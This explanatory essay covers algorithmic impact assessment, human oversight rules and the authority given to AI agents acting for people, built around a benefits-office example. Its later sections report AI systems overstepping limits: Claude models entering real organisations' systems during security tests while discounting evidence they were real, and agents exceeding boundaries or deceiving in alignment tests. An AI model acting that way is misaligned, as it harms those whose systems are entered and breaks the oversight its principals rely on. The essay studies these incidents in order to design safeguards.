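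The department gave the model 30 points, apparently out of 126 in that version of the tool. That score of 24% put the model at Level I, where the rules at the time required no notice, peer review or human decision. Questions about data contributed 18 of the points. The model's role in the decision, which the department described as partial automation, contributed 2. Three more points would have put the model at Level II.

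Some of the department's answers look generous. It rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", although it acknowledged that the model could mark a claim as unchanged when the person was owed more. It reported that the model identifies unchanged claims at a rate of 90%. If this means 90% of the claims it marks as unchanged really are, 100 of every 1,000 closed claims should have changed, some of them in the claimant's favour. The claimants who were owed more are in much the same position as the 900 people whose files nobody opens at the benefits office. The department also gave the same paragraph about reducing the backlog as its answer to six questions, including why the effects on rights, dignity and privacy would be small.

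As safeguards, the department's staff check a random sample of the claims that the model expects to stay the same, and an officer recalculates a claim if the claimant asks about it. The random checks are more useful, because a claimant may not know there is anything to ask about.

### Who checks the answers?

Peer review starts at Level II, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids the expert who might have noticed the error. The Government of Canada publishes the code for its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which shows the points for every answer, and an older version of the tool included an invitation for departments to use it as many times as they needed. Outsiders can use the code to check the calculations, but a department can also use it to see which answers would keep its system below a threshold. This doesn't show that any department has chosen its answers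 to get a lower score.

There is little evidence about how well departments comply. In April 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a register of 303 automated tools, most of them in federal agencies. The Canadian Press reported that the government's public registry then held only 18 assessments. The directive excludes tools that play no part in administrative decisions, as well as some older systems, so the difference isn't a count of violations. Still, the public could examine the government's reasoning for only a small share of the tools.

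In its fourth review of the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming compliance, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary. The signatures would show who is responsible for a false report, though departments would still be reporting on themselves. The directive is an internal government rule rather than a statute, so a claimant may find it hard to enforce in court.

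The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team that runs the tool calls it a work in progress. Some newer questions address problems like those in the insurance assessment. One, listed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), is about the harm to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. An honest answer would cover the 900 unflagged claimants as well as the 100 flagged ones.

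### Stakes, influence or both?

Canada grades systems mainly by stakes. The questionnaire covers whether automation is full or partial and whether the system makes judgments that need discretion, but not how many decisions the system changes. The benefits office would get the same questionnaire score whether seeing the fraud score changed 2 or 35 of every 100 suspensions. The 2024 draft would require departments to record overrides and use them to find problems. These records would help, although override rates alone don't measure influence.

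The EU's AI Act also starts with stakes, but it sorts systems into high-risk and other categories instead of adding up points. Systems listed as high-risk are exempt if they do not materially influence a decision. Influence also matters under Article 14, which requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures suited to each system's risks, autonomy and setting. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

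Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires an overseer who is prepared and able to intervene effectively, not just a person in the decision chain. A caseworker who signs every suspension letter is part of the process that needs overseeing. If the office also makes her the overseer, she has to watch for bad habits in her own work, such as agreeing with the system too quickly. Baum and Laux say a system's designers must plan for this double role. For example, the benefits office could have someone else review a sample of her cases.

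These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament approved a delay on 16 June 2026, after industry pressure and doubts that the EU could produce the supporting guidance in time, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). The duties for listed uses, such as decisions about benefits, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

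American federal guidance bases safeguards on both the stakes of a decision and AI's influence over it. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that falls short unless a senior official grants a waiver. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites requirements on notice, public consultation and human consideration from the 2024 memo that M-25-21 replaced. The minimum practices no longer include a separate duty to tell people that AI affected a decision against them.

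If the benefits office were an American federal agency, its score would probably be a principal basis for suspensions in the rushed version, where it changes 35 in 100. In the careful version, where it changes 2, the office could argue that the caseworker's reading of the file was the principal basis. But the score would still be the only basis for choosing which files to open. Agencies decide for themselves whether a use meets the definition, so this approach also depends on their honesty.

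Stakes are easier to judge before launch than influence is. The office knows from the start that a suspension can make someone lose their home, but it can't know how far caseworkers will follow the score until they have used it. A sensible rule would therefore set the first safeguards by the stakes and adjust them after a trial has measured the influence. Canada already requires departments to review their assessments on a schedule, so it could add a measure of influence to that review.

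### Green's case against relying on human oversight

The Canadian, European and American rules all rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies and found three common approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, some require that a human keep discretion to depart from the output, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

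Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. Researchers repeatedly find that people follow bad recommendations, override good ones and have trouble judging how accurate an algorithm is. Requiring meaningful involvement doesn't solve this if nobody knows how to achieve it. Telling a caseworker that she may disagree with the score doesn't help her recognise which 20 flags in 100 are wrong.

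He also objects that the requirement makes flawed tools easier to defend. A government can answer criticism of a tool by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and so avoid asking whether it should use the tool at all. Responsibility also moves from the agency and the vendor to front-line staff. At the benefits office, caseworkers catch 5 of the 20 wrong flags and sign the letters for the other 15. The director can call this human oversight and blame the caseworkers who signed.

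Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision at all and give empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. Second, the public must be able to review this justification, and a democratic body must approve it before the agency adopts the tool.

For the benefits office, the first stage would be a trial in which caseworkers review files whose correct answers the office already knows. If they caught only a quarter of the wrong flags, the office couldn't claim their review as an adequate safeguard. It would have to give them more time and information and test them again, or drop the score. The important change is that the office would have to prove that review works. Under most current policies, it can assume so until someone shows otherwise.

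Canada's questionnaire resembles the first stage because it asks whether the department considered alternatives without automation and why it preferred automation. But it doesn't require a trial of the human review. In the insurance assessment, the answer to the question about alternatives is the same standard paragraph about the backlog used elsewhere in the document, which suggests that a written justification may be worth little when nobody has to approve it.

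### Replies to Green

People do sometimes catch an automated system's errors. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, probably because they had information of their own. This weakens any claim that oversight can't work, but it fits Green's proposal fairly well, because an agency whose staff have independent information should find it easier to produce the evidence he asks for.

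People may also want a human decision-maker who listens to them, whatever the outcome, and Green's evidence doesn't count against that. But if that is why a person is involved, the office should have the caseworker talk with the claimant. A caseworker who only reads a score and signs a letter doesn't listen to the claimant and does little to protect her from error.

One weakness of Green's second stage is that a legislature can approve a tool as carelessly as a caseworker can approve a flag, as the Dutch Parliament seems to have done with SyRI. Legislatures also don't have time to review every document sorter. Requiring approval only for high-stakes systems would be more workable, but it would give agencies another reason to score their systems as low-stakes.

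In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and looks to how democracies manage fallible people in power. Democracies limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts review decisions because they don't assume officials will be wise. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from such practices: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability that includes review by courts, and transparency.

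The benefits office could apply several of these safeguards without new technology. It could rotate the people who audit the score, so that no one gets too used to it. Two caseworkers could decide separately on the suspensions that would do the most harm. Someone other than the manager who bought the score should judge whether it works. These measures have drawbacks, and a second caseworker helps less if both see the score first, because they may then make the same mistake.

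Laux and Green both doubt that an individual reviewer is a reliable safeguard, and both want the institution to take responsibility for whether review works. They differ mainly in emphasis. Green would make the agency show that a tool is justified before adopting it, while Laux concentrates on organising the people who oversee it. An agency could do both, using Green's first stage to test the arrangements Laux proposes.

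*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on human oversight by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some got advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

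This result supports Green's first argument. Like the Pakistani experiment with doctors trained in AI, it also raises doubts about how much Article 14 can achieve by making overseers aware of automation bias. Regulators have begun to recognise the problem. In September 2025 the EU's data protection supervisor published a non-binding report on flawed assumptions about human oversight, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

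The experiment doesn't test Laux's proposals, because it studied individuals rather than rotating auditors or groups with divided powers. One person looking at one hiring recommendation has little chance of noticing discrimination, which usually shows up only across many cases. An auditor with a year of decisions could compare the results for different groups of applicants. Nobody appears to have tested Laux's principles together in a working office, so the case for them rests largely on the analogy with democratic government.

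## How much authority should AI agents have to act for people?

If an AI wrongly advises a lender to refuse a loan, the lender can reject the advice before it affects the applicant. But an AI agent can send the refusal itself, so the lender may learn of the decision only afterwards.

Suppose the benefits office suspends a claimant's payment, and she tells her personal agent, "Get my payment back." The agent searches her email for payslips, fills in the office's form, decides that a weekend's babysitting counts as income, and accepts an offer to repay $300 at $25 a week. She made none of these choices herself. If the task involves 40 choices, and the agent makes each one as she would have wanted 99% of the time, it gets all 40 right only about two-thirds of the time (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67).

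An AI agent needs permission to read a person's email, write in their name, sign in to a benefits website and spend their money, whereas an adviser needs only someone willing to listen.

Companies now sell agents like this to the public. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan in December. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, each dot has its own computer, works through the apps the user connects, and can keep working between conversations. The user chooses what it may do on its own and can pause it at any time. According to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026), dots can sign in to websites through a password manager, and American Plus subscribers can now approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT. Meta's rival agent, Muse, reached more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada in a month and a half,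 according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a TV the user recently bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user has the final say over the refund, but the dot chose which purchase to look into, and the user will never hear about a discount it missed. The dot has the same kind of influence as the fraud score, which determines which files caseworkers open.

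### The user's role at each level

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They describe five levels, each named after the user's role. The right-hand column applies them to the claimant.

| Level | User's role | How the claimant and her agent would handle the appeal |
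|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She runs the appeal and asks the agent to find a payslip or summarise a letter |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can edit its drafts or take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and runs the appeal, and asks for her views along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential step |
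| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and she can only read its log or switch it off |

The role names can mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this scale alongside another, in which "consultant" describes the AI, which acts only when a person calls on it.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, because a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. They also separate autonomy from what an agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with access to a bank account may have to ask before each payment. An agent's autonomy level therefore describes only part of its authority. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their five levels of autonomy and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Those stricter controls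 make sense when agents have the same powers, but a level 5 agent that sorts holiday photos needs less control than a level 4 agent that can empty a savings account.

At level 4, the user is in much the same position as the benefits office's caseworker. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may lose interest and rubber-stamp requests, and that an agent may not reliably recognise consequential actions. Accepting a repayment plan obviously needs the claimant's approval, but counting the babysitting as income could cost her more, even though it looks like routine form-filling.

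Under one proposal, an independent body would issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. The developer would have to supply evidence, and would need a new certificate after a change such as giving the agent access to a database. Testers would find an agent's level by first letting it work alone, then increasing the user's involvement until the agent succeeded often enough.

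This test measures how much help an agent needs, which is a weakness because a more capable agent would get a higher autonomy level, although Feng and colleagues say that capability and autonomy are separate. A certificate that sets a maximum level should depend mainly on whether the agent stops and asks when it is supposed to.

### Permission with a scope, a limit and an end

A mandate for the claimant's agent might let it read her payslips from the past three months and upload them to the benefits website. It would forbid the agent from signing declarations, agreeing to repayments or spending money. The mandate would expire after 14 days, and she could withdraw it sooner.

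Several recent proposals would let other people's computers check limits like these. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues suggest digital credentials that identify the user, the agent and what the user has allowed it to do. The benefits website could then refuse a declaration from an agent allowed only to upload documents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, applies the idea to shopping. The user signs a mandate with conditions such as a maximum price, or signs the final basket if she is present. Her signature gives the shop and the payment provider proof of what she authorised.

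Agents can also delegate tasks to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent pass on only the permissions a subtask needs. If the claimant's agent used a translation agent to read a letter, it would give the translation agent access to that letter but not to the rest of her inbox.

How much authority to delegate depends partly on whether anyone can undo the result. Zheng and colleagues suggest broad delegation for routine, reversible actions and stronger authorisation for those that are costly or hard to reverse. The claimant can delete a draft, but a signed declaration may count against her even if she corrects it the next day. Withdrawing the agent's mandate wouldn't undo the declaration, because it stops only future actions. A one-hour delay on outgoing forms would give her a chance to intervene before they are sent.

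Setting limits in advance may also be the only way to control a fast agent. Baum and Laux argue that when agents act too quickly or on too large a scale for people to correct individual actions, people can still decide beforehand which actions to permit and revise those limits as they see how the agent behaves. But this requires some foresight. The claimant didn't address babysitting in her mandate because she didn't know the question would arise. If she tries to avoid surprises by requiring her approval for all 40 choices, using the agent will save her little work.

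### How much autonomy users give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use its model Claude as an agent. It drew on sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from other businesses' software. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude classified the data, so that staff did not have to read users' work.

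By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approval requests in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

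Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and it would be good news, since a user who interrupts is at least paying attention. However, experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Counting interruptions also doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed, which would require checking a sample of finished work.

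In the sample of tool calls, 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a human in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

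The 0.8% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it counts actions, not tasks. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the chance is likely lower for most tasks of that length. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can often test a result before using it, but a claimant can't test a benefits declaration in the same way.

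Anthropic recommends against laws that would require a person to approve every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence on rubber-stamping supports it. Its proposed alternative, that people be in a position to monitor and intervene effectively, would also need a test. Otherwise a firm could meet the requirement by providing a stop button without having anyone monitor the agent.

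### Handing over one's own judgement

People can also give an AI great influence without granting it any permissions. A chatbot that can't send messages may still write every word of a breakup text that its user copies and sends.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that risked weakening users' own judgement. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: the AI distorting the user's beliefs about reality, the user leaving moral judgements to the AI, and the user leaving value-laden decisions or actions to it.

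Severe risks were rare. The most common was the risk of distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

Most of these figures measure a risk, because transcripts rarely show what the user did next. Signs that people had acted on a false belief were rarer, at 0.048% of conversations, as were signs that they had acted against their own values, at 0.018%, or about 270 conversations in the sample. Some of these users had sent messages the AI drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

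The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a "moderate" case rated "severe" as agreement.

Users gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than to the average one, so a company that trains its models to win approval could encourage behaviour that users later regret. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may sometimes want to defer, and they don't treat deference as harmful in itself. Someone who follows a doctor's advice has usually not lost control of her life. That depends on whether the result fits her own values, which an agent's permission settings can't show.

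### When agents go beyond their limits

A mandate protects the claimant only if the agent keeps to it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that its own agents moved beyond their intended boundaries during internal tests.

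OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, its problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

The incidents show that an instruction is a weak limit, although they took place in security tests and so don't show how often a personal agent exceeds its authority when it handles email or shopping. If the claimant tells her agent not to sign anything but gives it her password, the agent can still sign without authority. Withholding the password would be safer. A company can also have a second system check each action. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists such a check, along with rules that users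 can write.

### Who is bound when an agent errs?

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt. A tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It awarded him about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation.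 The tribunal handles small claims and its rulings don't bind courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because an airline that wasn't responsible for its chatbot's mistakes would have little reason to correct them.

Two weeks later, the regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result. It held a business information service responsible for wrongly reporting that a company faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets. The service blamed an automated process, but the court reasoned that the service had chosen to publish information through software without a human check.

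In both cases an organisation tried to avoid responsibility for its own system. The claimant's position is different, because the agent that made the mistake was acting for her. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets programs form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. She could therefore be bound by the repayment plan without having read it. Whether she could recover the money from the agent's developer depends largely on the terms she accepted when she signed up.

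The law can protect users from an agent's extreme mistakes without releasing them from every bad bargain. The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) generally attributes a system's actions to the person using it. It also offers countries an optional exception for actions the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known this. Under that exception, the claimant might escape a plan to repay $30,000 on a $300 debt, but probably not a plan to repay $25 a week when she could have negotiated $15.

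A user's permission may also not be enough for an agent to use a website. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped through customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, reasoning that the customers had given permission but Amazon had not. An appeals court then put the order on hold. If Amazon's view prevails, the benefits office could decide whether claimants may use agents on its website. A ban would keep out reckless agents, but also agents that help people who can't fill in the form themselves.

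### Completing a task or governing

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued in public about how far this delegation should go. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Supporters of this view argue that it would be unreasonable, and perhaps morally wrong, to keep people in charge once an AI is better than anyone at curing diseases and averting disasters. They compare handing over control to letting cars drive themselves once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer.

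Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei favoured letting AI decide when lives or safety are at stake. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Critics fear that each such step makes the next one easier, until people have given up their freedom to choose. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

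Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He also said Axios had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of adopting slogans about human control without changing what they build. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

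The distinction between completing a task and governing is useful at the benefits office. A program that restores a payment once the documents check out completes a task under rules that people made, whereas one that chose how many claimants to investigate, or what counts as income, would be governing them. But many small tasks can add up to a policy. If claimants' agents and the office's agent negotiated every repayment plan, they would in effect set the terms on which poor people repay the state, even though no single agreement looks like an act of government. Life-critical cases are just as hard to classify. Choosing a treatment for one patient is a task, while choosing which patients get the last intensive-care beds is closer to governing.

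The term "human control" is just as vague. Wang's and Altman's companies both offer agents that act for people, so they too need to explain which decisions a person must make and what would make that person's approval more than a formality. Their public positions are closer than the quarrel makes them seem, since both sides say people should remain in charge of society while selling systems that take over more of its work.

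In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. When aims conflict, this should generally take priority over Claude's other ethical aims and over being helpful. Anthropic's stated reason is that training may have given the model mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone noticing. Claude may still refuse a task and object openly, but it should not resist oversight through deception or sabotage. Anthropic expects to let AI do more on its own as trust grows. It considers giving AI high-stakes power that nobody can take back a much larger step, which it wants to avoid for now where possible.

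People can lose the ability to take a power back even when the rules still allow it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will stop understanding the systems that run finance and politics. For example, if a benefits office dismissed its caseworkers after an agent had performed well for ten years, it could still cancel the agent's permissions in a minute, but it would have nobody left who knew how to review a case file.
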